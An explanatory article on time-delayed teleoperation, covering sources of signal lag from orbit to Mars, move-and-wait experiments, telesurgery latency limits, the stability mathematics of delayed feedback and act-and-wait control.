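# Time-delayed teleoperation and the shift to supervisory control

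## Remote control and where its delays come from

In teleoperation, a person directly controls a distant machine moment by moment. The person watches the scene, often through a camera, and moves a lever or jointed handle, and a remote arm or vehicle moves to match. Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues, in *Telerobotics*, list nuclear and chemical plants, bomb disposal, surgery through small incisions, live power lines and space among its uses. In most of these, the machine responds almost at once. When signals take seconds or minutes, teleoperation works badly or not at all, and engineers began to study why around 1960. Their main solution was supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and limits and monitors the machine, while a computer at the machine makes the fast corrections.

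### From shielded rooms to the Moon

Modern teleoperation began as a way to handle radioactive material. In the late 1940s Raymond Goertz and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois built an electric arm that worked behind a radiation shield, with a separate switch for each motion. It could carry loads, but it was slow. Goertz recalls in *Human Factors in Design of Remote-Handling Equipment* that operators worked by trial and error, and that one wrist control worked in reverse whenever the tongs had swung round to the opposite side.

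Argonne's next design linked two arms through the shield, so that when the operator moved one, the other copied it. Older papers call the operator-side device the "master" and the remote arm the "slave". Each arm had seven motions: three to move an object through space, three to turn it and one to grip. For jobs within the arm's reach and strength, Goertz estimated that the linked pair was about ten times as fast as the switch-operated arm. But an Air Force laboratory had reported that jobs took six to ten times as long with the linked arms as with bare hands, and Goertz thought even that was optimistic, because the testers had picked jobs that the arm could do.

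The linkage also carried forces in both directions, so a push on the remote arm moved the operator's handle. Goertz considered this very important. An arm has to touch an object before moving it, so manipulation is "a series of collisions", and an arm that does not yield on contact hits hard. He recommended the same two-way linkage for arms on space vehicles, where a stiff arm could easily punch a hole in the craft.

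Because gears and cables kept the operator close to the wall, Argonne replaced them with pairs of electric motors, wired so that a torque on one appeared as an equal and opposite torque on the other. According to a later technical brief by Goertz, Grimson and colleagues, eyesight was then the main limit on distance, and television removed that limit. Sheridan writes in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Robotics* that the operator could now sit at any distance, that the US Navy fitted remote arms to submarines, and that offshore oil and cable companies used them in place of divers.

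Remote control works at any distance only if the signals come back quickly. NASA was already planning to drive a vehicle on the Moon from Earth, and it paid for a study at Stanford University of how the lag would affect the driver. Adams (1961) describes the problem in *An Investigation of the Effects of the Time Lag*. The round-trip delay, T, is the time from sending a command to seeing its result. The television picture shows the vehicle as it was half of T ago, and a command sent now will reach it half of T from now, so the driver is steering by a picture that will be T out of date when the command takes effect. For the Moon, T is about 2.6 seconds, in which a vehicle moving at a walking pace of 1.5 metres a second covers nearly 4 metres.

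A driver can partly compensate for this by mentally adding the effects of the commands sent during the last T seconds, which have not yet shown up in the picture, and working out where the vehicle must be. Adams calls this "mental gymnastics". It is easy at very low speed but gets harder as the vehicle speeds up or the ground gets rougher. It also assumes that the vehicle does exactly what the commands specify, which rarely happens on rough terrain. Sheridan notes that the Surveyor spacecraft, which landed on the Moon later in the 1960s, demonstrated the problems of delay on a real mission.

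### Feedback and gain

A person who adjusts a shower tap with one hand under the water is using feedback, which is information about the result of one action that guides the next. Control that uses feedback in this way is called closed-loop control. Someone who turns the tap to a remembered mark and steps in without testing the water is using open-loop control, which works if the boiler heats the water as it did the day before.

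Gain, written K, is how strongly a controller corrects a given error. A bather who finds the shower too cold can give the hot tap a hard twist (high gain) or a slight one (low gain). In an ordinary shower, the hard twist reaches the right temperature sooner and has no drawback. But if the water takes five seconds to travel through a long pipe from the tap, the bather feels the right temperature five seconds after it has left the tap. A bather who opens the tap fast enough to warm the water by 2 degrees every second, and stops when it feels right, will end up with water 10 degrees too hot. Turning the tap half as fast reduces the overshoot to 5 degrees but takes longer to warm the water, so the delay forces the bather to choose between speed and steadiness.

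Teleoperation has the same loop, with the operator's eye and hand at one end and the remote arm at the other. An arm like Goertz's adds another loop through the force the operator feels in the hand.

### Four sources of lag

Signal travel time sets a minimum delay that no engineering can reduce. Adams takes the mean distance to the Moon as 239,000 miles, or about 384,600 kilometres. Light and radio waves cover 299,792 kilometres a second, so the one-way time is 384,600 ÷ 299,792 = 1.28 seconds, and the round trip is twice that. The delay to Mars is much longer, and it varies more because the distance between Earth and Mars changes as they circle the Sun. Space Daily's *Radio signals take between three and 22 minutes to cross the distance* (2026) gives a range of about 3 to 22.4 minutes one way. The extreme case is the Voyager 1 probe. *It's Official! Voyager 1 Is The First Spacecraft To Reach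 One Light-Day* (Starr, 2026) reports that the probe reached a distance of 25.9 billion kilometres on 18 November 2026, which a radio signal takes a full day to cross. Slower signals cause delays over much shorter distances. Underwater vehicles without a cable often communicate by sound, which covers less than 2 kilometres a second in water, so a vehicle 1 kilometre away has a round trip of more than a second.

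Relays and data processing can add far more delay than distance does. A radio signal takes little more than a millisecond to travel the 400 kilometres from low orbit to the ground. In 1993, the German ROTEX experiment put the first remotely controlled robot into space, aboard a Space Shuttle, with a round-trip delay of 6 to 7 seconds. A later German arm, ROKVISS, worked outside the International Space Station from 2004 to 2010 with a delay of about 20 milliseconds. Niemeyer and colleagues attribute the short delay to a direct radio link between the station and the operators. In *Teleoperation With Time Delay*, Penin and Matsumoto (2002) put the usual delay for low orbit at 5 to 7 seconds and attribute it mainly to data processing in relay stations. They also give 0.4 seconds as the minimum possible for low orbit, but ROKVISS went well below that two years later.

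Low bandwidth also adds delay by limiting how often the operator gets a new picture. Penin and Matsumoto describe the robot experiments on the satellite ETS-7, where a link of 1.5 megabits a second could carry three pictures a second from one view and one a second from another. The picture from the slower view could be a second old before counting any other delay.

The table gives typical delays. The figures for Jupiter and Neptune come from the same division as the lunar one, using each planet's average distance from the Sun, 778 million and 4.5 billion kilometres. The relayed lunar figure is an estimate. It adds Penin and Matsumoto's round figure of 3 seconds for the Moon to their 5 to 7 seconds for low orbit, which come mainly from processing in relay stations.

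| Where the machine is | One way | Round trip | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low orbit, direct link | – | about 0.02 s | ROKVISS, in Niemeyer and colleagues |
| Low orbit, through ground relays | – | 5–7 s | Penin and Matsumoto |
| Moon, direct | 1.28 s | 2.6 s | Adams |
| Moon, through similar relays | – | about 8–10 s | estimate |
| Mars at its nearest | about 3 min | about 6 min | Space Daily |
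| Mars at its farthest | 22.4 min | about 45 min | Space Daily |
| Jupiter | about 43 min | about 1.4 h | calculated |
| Neptune | about 4.2 h | about 8.3 h | calculated |
| Voyager 1, November 2026 | 24 h | 48 h | Starr |

These figures exclude the time when there is no link at all. As Mars turns, a rover has no line of sight to Earth for about 12 hours a day, according to Jspace News' *Perseverance and Mars Odyssey halt science over faults* (2026). A rover can send data directly to Earth, but that link is too slow for its pictures and measurements. It sends those to spacecraft orbiting Mars, at up to 2 megabits a second, so it has to wait for one to pass overhead. Longer interruptions occur when Mars passes nearly behind the Sun, and mission teams stop sending commands until it comes out again.

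People also need time to read the data that has arrived, agree on what it means, and write and check the next commands. A fault on NASA's Perseverance rover shows how much of the delay this can account for. On 30 October 2026, the rover's main radio for communicating with orbiters failed to report to the onboard computer, and engineers then found the backup transmitting at about half its proper power. Almost three weeks later, they were still looking for the causes, and the rover's science work was on hold. Signals take at most 45 minutes to travel to Mars and back, so the speed of light accounts for very little of those three weeks. Diagnosis accounts for much of the rest, and the slow direct link to Earth, the only link the engineers had left, accounts for some of it.

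### Signal delay and the command cycle

Contact gaps and the time people need for their work set the pace of Mars operations, and T has little effect on it. A command cycle is one round of receiving data, planning, sending commands and letting the machine carry them out. Rover teams usually complete one per sol, a Martian day of about 24 hours and 40 minutes. The rover carries out its instructions, sends its results to an orbiter, and waits overnight while people on Earth prepare the next instructions.

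That cycle is about 33 times as long as a signal's round trip when Mars is farthest from Earth, and nearly 250 times as long when Mars is nearest. Even at the greatest distance, 16 consecutive exchanges would fit into the 12 hours when Earth is in the rover's sky. Even if radio signals reached Mars instantly, the team would still spend most of the day planning and waiting for an orbiter to pass.

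T determines whether a person can steer the machine at all, while the command cycle determines how much the machine gets done in a month and how long it may keep doing the wrong thing before anyone corrects it. Faster relays can shorten T only as far as the speed of light allows. More orbiters, more antennas or quicker planning can shorten the command cycle.

### What delay does to the work

The most obvious effect of delay is that work takes longer. Suppose a job takes 50 small movements and the operator wants to see the result of each before making the next. On the Moon, the waiting adds a little over 2 minutes. In low orbit, where relays make each wait 6 seconds, it adds 5 minutes. With Mars at its farthest, it adds 37 hours even if the link never breaks, and at one movement per sol the job takes 50 sols. When Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, put a lag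 between an operator's control and a remote arm, most operators began, without being told to, to make a short movement and then wait for its result.

Operators who do not wait risk instability, in which their corrections make the errors grow. The bather with the long pipe comes close to this when, after being scalded, they twist the tap back just as hard and the water is too cold five seconds later. Penin and Matsumoto explain more generally that a correction arriving half a cycle late pushes the system in the direction it is already moving, and with enough gain, each swing is larger than the last.

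Delay harms force feedback most, the feature Goertz most wanted for space. Sheridan reports that both theory and experiment rule out continuously feeding delayed forces back to the hand on the control, because the late push disturbs the operator's intended movement. The two German arms fit this finding. ROTEX, with a delay of 6 to 7 seconds, had no force feedback in the loop, while ROKVISS, with a delay of 20 milliseconds, gave its operators a detailed sense of touch.

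Waiting avoids the instability, but it doesn't help with events that finish before anyone can respond, such as a gripped object slipping or an arm striking a surface in a fraction of a second. Sheridan points out that preventing a collision or a dropped object can require faster reactions than a distant operator has, even on a link with no delay. On Mars, even a response needed within minutes can be too fast for an operator on Earth. When Perseverance's radio fell silent, the onboard computer counted 25 missed signals, about 100 seconds' worth, then switched to the backup radio and shut down everything inessential. Even with Mars at its nearest, news of the silence would have taken about three minutes to reach Earth.

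## How people work through a delay

Ferrell's operators fell into a habit that engineers call move-and-wait. After each open-loop movement, the operator holds still until the picture has caught up, sees how far off the arm is, and makes another, usually smaller, movement. Because the arm stays put during the wait, each correction starts from a picture that is still accurate.

### Counting the waits

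Some engineers had expected a delay to make remote manipulation impossible. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, tested it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with a very simple remote arm, which could only move in two directions and close its grip. Operators used it to grasp a small block, with delays of 0, 1, 2.1 and 3.2 seconds. They could do it, and the researchers could predict how long it would take from measurements that did not depend on the delay. Their rule comes to this:

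t(I) = t₀(I) + N(I) × (tᵣ + T)

Here, I is an index of the task's difficulty, t(I) is the task time with a delay, and t₀(I) is the time without one. N(I) is the number of corrective movements, each of which requires one wait. The operator's reaction time is tᵣ, which Sheridan and Ferrell set at 0.2 seconds, and T is the round-trip delay. If a task takes 5 seconds without delay and needs four waits, a 3-second delay increases the time to 5 + 4 × (0.2 + 3) = 17.8 seconds.

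Under this rule, each extra second of delay adds N seconds to the job, so completion time rises linearly with delay. Ferrell later used a modified version to predict times for more complex tasks. *Models of the effect of teleoperation transmission delay on robot movement time* (Hoffmann and Drury, 2019) discusses a 2018 experiment in which delay also had a linear effect on people steering a simple robot.

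Precise jobs need more waits because a long movement made without feedback usually misses by more than a short one. Suppose each movement misses by a tenth of its length. A 20-centimetre movement ends 2 centimetres off, a second movement cuts the error to 2 millimetres, and a third cuts it to 0.2 millimetres. Each tenfold gain in precision requires one more movement and one more wait. This is why Ferrell's index of difficulty is the logarithm of the ratio between the distance to be covered and the error allowed at the end. Ferrell found that the number of waits rose linearly with this index.

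### Where the time goes

An arm that only slides and grips avoids much of what makes manipulation hard, such as turning an object to fit a hole. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, repeated the work with one of Argonne's electric arms, which had six joints and closely followed the operator's arm and hand. Black switched off its force feedback and delayed the picture by 3.5 seconds by running videotape through two recorders. The first recorded what the camera saw, and the second, 67 centimetres further along the tape's path, played it to the operator.

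Three students practised for four and a half hours each and then did three tasks: stacking one block on another, moving a peg from one hole to another, and lowering a plate with a hole in it onto a peg. Each task had an easy version and a hard version, which used smaller blocks or a tighter hole. The students did each version ten times with the delay and ten times without, for a total of 360 runs.

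All three moved and waited, although nobody had suggested it. Their first movements were too large in every direction, but practice reduced the overshoot. The delay made the tasks take roughly ten times as long. Black treats that ratio as a coincidence of this delay, and a longer or shorter one would have changed it. When Black plotted completion time against the number of waits, the points fell close to a straight line, as Ferrell's had. Each wait added slightly more than 3.5 seconds, as the formula predicts when it includes reaction time.

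Black also timed how long the students took to grasp the object, carry it most of the way, and position it in each task. Carrying took a smaller share of the total time with the delay than without it, because a few large, careless movements covered most of the distance. Positioning took a larger share, because it needed many small movements with a wait after each. The share spent on grasping stayed about the same.

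The delay also made it harder for the students to judge depth, which television shows poorly. Without a delay, they had found the right spot by moving the object quickly back and forth around it. With a 3.5-second delay they couldn't do this, and they often lowered the peg in front of the hole or behind it. They made this mistake with wide holes as well as narrow ones, which may be why hole size had a less clear effect on positioning the peg when there was a delay. For the plate, by contrast, hole size made a clear difference with the delay and little difference without it. So the number of waits depended on how well the operator could see the error as well as on how much error the task allowed.

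Even waiting took effort, because breathing alone could move the operator's hand enough to spoil a careful alignment. Black recommended a brake to lock the arm during each wait. Sometimes a student pressed the gripper so hard against the table that it could no longer move sideways. Without force feedback, the student could go through several rounds of moving and waiting before noticing.

### Longer delays

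McCandlish (1967), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, tested delays of up to 12.8 seconds. A computer drew a pair of fingers, a block and a hole on a screen, and the operator turned knobs to set the fingers' speed. Once the fingers held the block, they sped up and slowed down only gradually, as if the block were heavy. Operators at first tried to steer continuously through the delay but soon changed to moving and then waiting, which avoids instability. A visitor who kept steering with a 3.2-second delay made the block swing more and more widely.

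Three engineering students, including McCandlish, each completed ten runs at each delay, putting the block into a hole with 1.8 millimetres to spare. They worked entirely by hand, without the automatic routines that McCandlish tested separately. The table gives each student's average time in seconds. The last row shows the increase from no delay to the longest delay, divided by 12.8.

| Round-trip delay | D.B. | K.C. | S.M. |
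|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 90.4 | 90.7 | 72.4 |
| 3.2 s | 119.0 | 126.8 | 120.4 |
| 8.0 s | 173.9 | 198.4 | 167.3 |
| 12.8 s | 260.0 | 230.4 | 287.0 |
| Seconds added per second of delay | 13.3 | 10.9 | 16.8 |

D.B.'s average rose by 169.6 seconds, or 13.25 seconds for each second of delay. By Sheridan and Ferrell's rule, D.B. must have waited about 13 times per run. That is plausible because D.B. sent about 32 commands per run at the longest delay. Each movement needs one command to start it and another to stop it, so D.B. could have made at most 16 movements.

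The line is only roughly straight. For the three students together, each second of delay added about 12 seconds up to a delay of 8 seconds, and between 16 and 17 seconds beyond that. McCandlish thought performance had begun to deteriorate at the longest delays. Practice also affects the slope. D.B. later repeated the 12.8-second runs and averaged 210.2 seconds, which would lower the slope from 13.25 to 9.4. But D.B. failed ten times while completing those ten runs, compared with four times in the first set. A run failed if, for example, the fingers crushed the block or hit the ground. The averages leave out failed runs, so they understate the effect the delay would have had with a real arm and a real object.

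The instructions also affected the times. McCandlish asked the students to use as few commands as possible and not to hurry. Moving very slowly would have suited that aim. Most of them tried it at first but soon gave it up because they wanted to "get things done".

If a signal took 20 minutes, or 1,200 seconds, to travel to Mars and back, D.B.'s rate would give 90.4 + 13.25 × 1,200 = 15,990 seconds, or nearly four and a half hours, to put one block into one hole. K.C.'s rate would give about 3 hours 40 minutes and S.M.'s about 5 hours 40 minutes. These figures are rough illustrations, not forecasts, because 20 minutes is more than 90 times the longest delay McCandlish tested. Someone who had to wait 20 minutes after every movement would probably plan each one much more carefully and need fewer of them, but hours of waiting might make the operator tired or careless.

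Three operators are too few to show how much people differ or to predict reliably how much time anyone else would lose per second of delay. S.M. lost about 50% more time per second of delay than K.C. But each student did the same task many times at each delay, so the comparison between delays did not depend on differences between people. On three quite different devices (a two-direction arm, a six-joint arm and a simulated one), operators moved and waited, and the time they needed rose roughly in line with the delay or the number of waits. This is strong evidence of how delay slows this kind of work, though the exact rates are uncertain.

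The simplicity of the tasks is a more serious limit. Black chose short tasks because long ones with a delay had tired people out in early trials, so the results don't cover fatigue or hours of work. Blocks and pegs also stay still while the operator waits, which makes move-and-wait look safer than it would be with moving objects.

### Driving on the Moon

Surveyor's operators had already dealt with the communication delay between Earth and the Moon, and the crews who drove the Soviet Lunokhod rovers had to work through it too. Lunokhod 1 landed in November 1970 and could not drive itself, so a crew on Earth drove it. StarDate (2020) lists a commander, a driver, a navigator, an engineer and an antenna operator.

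The driver steered by still images. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the rover's cameras sent single frames 7 to 20 seconds apart, on top of a signal delay of about 3 seconds. A driver whose command took effect just after the camera had taken a frame might not see the result for more than 20 seconds. SpaceNews also gives a visual delay of up to 20 seconds. StarDate's figure of just over 4 seconds is probably closer to the best case. The commander could stop the rover with a button, but it would keep moving until the danger had appeared in a frame and the stop command had reached the Moon. A rover moving at 20 centimetres a second covers 4 metres in 20 seconds.

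McCandlish had tested a milder version of this problem. With a delay of 3.2 seconds, operators who saw the screen for only 0.6 seconds in every 4.3 took between 18 and 42 per cent longer than when they could watch continuously, depending on how sluggishly the fingers responded. McCandlish concluded that a slow picture link might be good enough for remote work. The Lunokhod crews managed with an even slower one. One driver, Dovgan, recalled decades later that driving on the Moon felt even easier than on the training ground. The rover covered more than six miles in almost 11 months, an average of about 30 metres a day, including the lunar nights, when it closed its lid to keep warm.

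Lunokhod 2 lasted only about four months. Smithsonian Magazine reports that repeated testing before launch had shortened the life of its communications system, and that the crew drove much faster to compensate, which caused other problems. Both Lunokhod rovers had the same signal delay, so the crew's pace depended partly on how much risk they would accept.

### When the operator cannot pause

A rover driver can stop and wait for the next picture, but a surgeon operating a robot from another city has less freedom to wait, because the patient keeps breathing and may start to bleed. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, Korte, Nair and colleagues (2014) tested what happens when operators have to keep going. Twelve men guided the tip of a general-purpose robot arm through a course of eight gates, with added delays of up to 2.5 seconds.

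When the men had no time limit, they began to pause between movements once the added delay reached about 1.5 seconds, which kept them accurate but slowed them down. The researchers then set a 90-second limit and used beeps and an on-screen signal to show when to pass each gate. Under this limit, errors kept growing beyond 1.5 seconds of added delay, and some of the men did not finish in time. Experienced operators did much better than novices. Korte and colleagues put the threshold at 1.5 to 2 seconds, but the evidence for such a precise figure is weak because the picture was already 0.25 to 0.5 seconds late before they added any delay, and under time pressure only the experienced operators showed a statistically significant rise in error. The change in behaviour is more convincing, since the men lost some of their accuracy when the researchers prevented them from pausing.

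Shorter delays also hurt performance, even when operators don't stop to wait. *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) reports an experiment in which drivers of a mobile robot first became significantly slower and less accurate when the delay rose from 200 to 300 milliseconds. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) describes operators who overshoot, wait and then move back to correct, and finds little benefit in cutting the delay below about 100 milliseconds.

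A delay matters less when things move only a short distance during it and the task leaves room for error. Two of McCandlish's operators failed to notice a delay of 270 milliseconds and refused to believe it was there. The simulated fingers in those runs moved at no more than 6 millimetres a second, so they could travel only 1.6 millimetres during the delay, and the hole had more than 5 millimetres of clearance.

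Researchers disagree about how much delay a surgeon can tolerate. *Communication Requirements in 5G-Enabled Healthcare Applications* reviews older experiments. In one, a surgeon in Baltimore worked on tasks in Singapore and judged delays below 700 milliseconds acceptable. In another, the maximum was about 600. *Spatiotemporal Context-dependent Personalized Movement Compensation in Delayed Telemanipulation* (2026) cites an upper limit of 330 to 500 milliseconds, while *Optimal Motion Scaling for Delayed Telesurgery* (2025) reports that surgeons begin to feel impeded at about 200.

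*Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery* reports the lowest limit, from an experiment in which the scene itself moved. In the experiment, 34 people with different amounts of surgical experience used a surgical robot with delays of up to 300 milliseconds. They were already slower at 70 milliseconds than with no delay. Up to 100 milliseconds, people with experience of robotic surgery still did at least as well as less experienced people with no delay. The limit of 100 milliseconds is therefore the longest delay their skill could make up for, and they might still have worked faster with a shorter one.

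Tests on live animals have shown less clear effects of delay. In *Effects of communication delay in the dual cockpit remote robotic surgery system*, eight senior surgeons and eight trainees operated on pigs with delays of up to 200 milliseconds. Operating times did not differ significantly, but the senior surgeons tended to give lower ratings once the delay reached 150 milliseconds. The study had so few surgeons that it could easily have missed a modest slowdown.

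These limits measure different effects of delay. A surgeon may notice a delay long before it slows the work, and the work may slow long before the operation fails. *Feasibility of long-range telesurgical robotic radical gastrectomy in a live porcine model* finds no consensus on an acceptable delay. It cites simulator studies in which surgeons could work with delays below 200 milliseconds but failed to complete tasks with delays above 800. In *Latency thresholds in telesurgery*, Asif, Javaid and colleagues (2026) ask whether current clinical claims are too optimistic.

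Surgical teams can avoid much of this uncertainty by using fast wired links. The pig operations in the long-range study had delays of 107 to 132 milliseconds over international networks. *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system* reports a delay of about 12 milliseconds in five operations on human patients. A disconnected local cable caused the only interruption to the surgeon's commands, and a surgeon at the bedside took over.

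## Why delayed corrections make a system unstable

Suppose the water in the shower with the long pipe again takes 5 seconds to reach the bather and starts 10 degrees too cold. This time, the further the water feels from the right temperature, the faster the bather turns the tap. For each degree of error, the bather warms the water by 0.4 degrees a second, or 4 degrees a second at the start.

After 2.5 seconds the water leaving the tap is the right temperature, but the bather still feels cold water and keeps turning. The first comfortable water reaches the bather at 7.5 seconds, when the water leaving the tap is 15 degrees too hot. The bather then turns the tap back and makes the water nearly 21 degrees too cold, then turns it up again and makes the water nearly 29 degrees too hot. A bather who responds half as strongly also overshoots, but only by 5 degrees. The next two swings are about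 2.4 degrees and 1 degree, and the water soon settles.

### Two limits on gain

Budd (2021), in *The shower equation*, writes this problem as a differential equation, which also fits a remote arm. Let x(t) be the error at time t, such as the distance between a gripper and its target. Then:

dx/dt = −K × x(t − T)

The left side is how fast the error is changing now. The right side is the correction, which depends on the error T seconds ago. The gain, K, is the share of the observed error that the operator removes per second, so the first bather has a K of 0.4 per second and the second has 0.2. The minus sign means that the correction opposes the observed error. T covers every delay in the loop, including the operator's reaction time. Whether the lag comes before or after the operator's decision does not affect stability.

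Without a delay, the error shrinks steadily at any gain, and a higher gain shrinks it faster. A delay makes the error's behavior depend on the gain multiplied by the delay, K × T, which is 2 for the first bather and 1 for the second.

To find where stability ends, look for a swing that neither grows nor shrinks. Such a swing has the form x(t) = A cos(ωt), where A is its size and ω is its frequency in radians per second. Putting this into the equation gives:

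ω sin(ωt) = K cos(ωt − ωT)

A sine wave is a cosine wave delayed by a quarter of a cycle, or π/2 radians. The two sides therefore match if ω = K and ωT = π/2, so K × T = π/2, or about 1.57. No smaller positive product allows a steady swing, so the error, which dies away at very low gain, keeps dying away as the gain rises until the product reaches π/2. Above that limit, the swings grow.

A stricter limit applies if the error must shrink without swinging past zero. An error that shrinks smoothly has the form x(t) = e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718 and r is the rate of shrinking. Putting this into the equation gives:

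K × T = rT × e^(−rT)

The right side is largest when rT = 1, where it equals 1/e, or about 0.37. If K × T is any higher, no value of r works and the error oscillates. Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, gives the same two thresholds. When K × T is at most 1/e, an error that starts constant shrinks without overshooting. Between 1/e and π/2, the error swings but dies away, and above π/2 the swings grow without limit.

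### How slow is safe?

Both limits apply to the product K × T, so doubling the delay T halves the gain K an operator can safely use. For the Moon, with T = 2.6 seconds, the swings grow if K is above 1.57 ÷ 2.6 = 0.60 per second, and overshoot begins above 0.37 ÷ 2.6 = 0.14 per second. For a Mars loop of 20 minutes, or 1,200 seconds, the limits are 0.0013 and 0.00031 per second.

The last column of the table shows how long an error takes to shrink to a tenth of its starting size at the highest gain that avoids overshoot. Solving the equation one delay period at a time gives about 3.6 × T.

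| Link | T | Swings grow above this K (per second) | Overshoot begins above this K (per second) | Time to cut the error to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low orbit, direct | 0.02 s | 79 | 18 | 0.07 s |
| Moon, direct | 2.6 s | 0.60 | 0.14 | 9 s |
| Low orbit, through relays | 6 s | 0.26 | 0.061 | 22 s |
| Mars, example distance | 20 min | 0.0013 | 0.00031 | 72 min |

To move a gripper 10 centimetres to its target without overshooting, an operator can start it at 1.4 centimetres a second on the Moon, but at less than 2 millimetres a minute on Mars. Allowing an overshoot of about 4 per cent cuts the time on Mars from 72 minutes to about 42, but raising the gain further causes larger swings that take longer to die away.

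A machine with a low gain also corrects poorly for anything that keeps pushing it off target. If an arm drifts by 1 millimetre a second, the error grows until the correction cancels the drift, which happens at an error of 1 ÷ K millimetres. At the highest gain that avoids overshoot, this error is about 7 millimetres on the Moon and 3.3 metres on Mars. An error of 3.3 metres makes continuous correction from Earth useless on Mars, even when it is stable.

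The same product helps explain why a delay can disrupt one task and go unnoticed in another. Penin and Matsumoto cite experiments by Ferrell and colleagues in which people lost coordination during continuous control with a delay of 0.3 seconds. In McCandlish's experiment, a delay of nearly that length went unnoticed because the slow simulated fingers kept K low.

### Phase lag

Engineers often describe the effect of delay as phase lag, which is how far behind a swing its correction arrives, measured as a fraction of the swing's cycle. A full cycle is 360 degrees, so for a swing that repeats f times a second:

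phase lag in degrees = 360 × f × T

With the Moon's 2.6-second delay, the correction to a swing that takes a minute lags by about 16 degrees and still works mostly against the error. If the swing takes 5.2 seconds, the correction lags by 180 degrees, or half a cycle, so it reinforces the movement it was meant to oppose.

In the shower equation, growth begins at a slower swing, with a period of four times the delay, or 10.4 seconds for the Moon and 80 minutes for the Mars example. The delay then accounts for only a quarter of a cycle. The other quarter arises because the correction sets how fast the error changes, and a swinging error peaks a quarter of a cycle after it was rising fastest.

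Penin and Matsumoto describe a simple remedy in which the controller keeps its gain low for fast swings and corrects only slow ones. The loop stays stable as long as it responds weakly at any frequency where the lag reaches half a cycle. However, the controller no longer corrects quick errors, including those caused by a slip or a bump.

### Why delayed forces are worse than delayed pictures

An operator can ignore a delayed picture until it catches up, but delayed force feedback is harder to ignore because it moves the hand holding the control. The remote arm then copies this movement as if the operator had intended it.

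Suppose the remote arm touches a wall. After a delay, the contact force reaches the operator's handle and pushes it back. That movement commands the arm to retreat, so the arm leaves the wall and the force disappears. The operator is still pushing forward, so when the resistance later vanishes at the handle, the handle moves forward again. The arm hits the wall a second time, perhaps harder, and the cycle repeats even though the operator didn't choose any of the later movements.

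The wall also affects the gain. Pressing a millimetre into metal produces far more force than pressing a millimetre into rubber, so a system that is stable on a soft surface can be unstable on a hard one. *Stability and Transparency in Mixed Reality Bilateral Human Teleoperation* (2024) warns that even a small delay can destabilise force feedback.

Operators can resist the push by tensing their muscles, which makes the arm stiffer and absorbs some of the motion. Chapel, in *Performance Limitations of Bilateral Force Reflection Imposed by Operator Dynamic Characteristics*, measured how much resistance they can provide. Five people held a handle while a motor pushed it back and forth between one and six times a second, too strongly for them to stop it. Each person used minimum, moderate and maximum effort. Chapel concluded that people could not stabilise a system that needed them to add more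 than about 2.6 newtons per millimetre of stiffness. For prolonged work, the limit was about 1.8.

As the delay grows, the operator's arm must supply more stiffness or damping, which becomes tiring and then impossible. Engineers can avoid this by weakening the force that reaches the handle, but Chapel calculated that with several seconds of delay, the force would have to be so weak that the operator would effectively have no force feedback. Tests of five people pushing in one direction can't establish the exact limit for everyone, but muscles cannot make up for an ever longer delay.

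Delayed forces also mislead the operator. *Framework for Human Haptic Perception With Delayed Force Feedback*, by Fu, van Paassen and colleagues, reports experiments in which people underestimated the stiffness, mass and damping of what they were touching. An operator who thinks a surface is softer than it is may press too hard.

These problems do not rule out force feedback at every long delay. In 1966, Ferrell tested it in simple positioning tasks with several delays up to 3 seconds. Imaida, Yokokohji and colleagues (2004), in *Ground–Space Bilateral Teleoperation of ETS-VII Robot Arm by Direct Bilateral Coupling*, cite this experiment to argue against the common view that direct force feedback stops being useful at about 1 second. They think the limit depends on the difficulty of the task. Positioning is much easier than fitting parts together, so Ferrell's experiment alone is weak support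 for their view.

In 1999, Imaida and colleagues controlled the arm on the Japanese satellite ETS-7 from the ground, with a round-trip delay of 6 to 7 seconds. Operators felt the real contact forces and put a peg into a hole with 0.4 millimetres of clearance, without seeing the camera pictures. But the handle could not supply enough damping to guarantee stability, so the researchers relied on simulations in which the system stayed stable under realistic conditions. A safety rule also limited the arm's tip to 2 millimetres a second. The researchers note that with such a delay an operator has to move very slowly or move and then wait. Engineers have since developed other remedies, many of which limit the energy that the delayed link can add.

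### Breaking the loop

Move-and-wait avoids growing swings because the operator never responds to a picture that leaves out commands already on their way.

Suppose each movement removes a fraction b of the visible error. Each movement then multiplies the error by 1 − b, so after n movements the error is (1 − b)ⁿ times the original. The error shrinks whenever b is between 0 and 2. If b is 1, the operator hits the target exactly. If b is 1.5, the first movement overshoots by half the original distance, but the operator still gets closer each time. *Stability conditions for scalar delay differential equations with a nondelay term* (2016) gives the same range for a closely related system, in which the controller reads the error at regular intervals and corrects at a constant speed until the next reading.

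This condition does not depend on the delay. A longer delay makes each round take longer, but it cannot make the errors grow. An operator who misses by a tenth of each movement has a b of 0.9 or 1.1, so each round cuts the error to a tenth. With a 20-minute delay, a round takes a little over 20 minutes, while continuous correction without overshoot takes 72 minutes to achieve the same reduction. Ferrell's operators had therefore found a method that can be both safer and faster than careful steering.

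Act-and-wait control applies a similar idea to an automatic controller. The controller switches off for at least one full delay, then switches on for a period no longer than the wait. While it is on, it uses measurements that the machine made while the controller was off, so they already reflect its previous corrections. The error at the end of each cycle then depends only on the machine's state at the start of the cycle, whereas under continuous control it also depends on everything that happened during the previous T seconds.

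In *Act-and-Wait Strategy for Mitigating the Effect of Latency in Remote Driving*, Ji, van den Boom and colleagues (2024) simulated a vehicle moving at 2.5 metres a second that had to return to a straight line using delayed information about its sideways position and heading. With steering gains chosen for a 0.5-second delay, the vehicle became unstable when the delay rose to 1 second. Switching the controller on and off made it stable again with the same gains.

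Ji and colleagues then compared the two methods with a 1-second delay, using the best gains for each. The ordinary controller took about 10 seconds to bring the vehicle back to the line. The act-and-wait controller took 4 seconds, in two cycles that each had 1 second of waiting and 1 second of steering.

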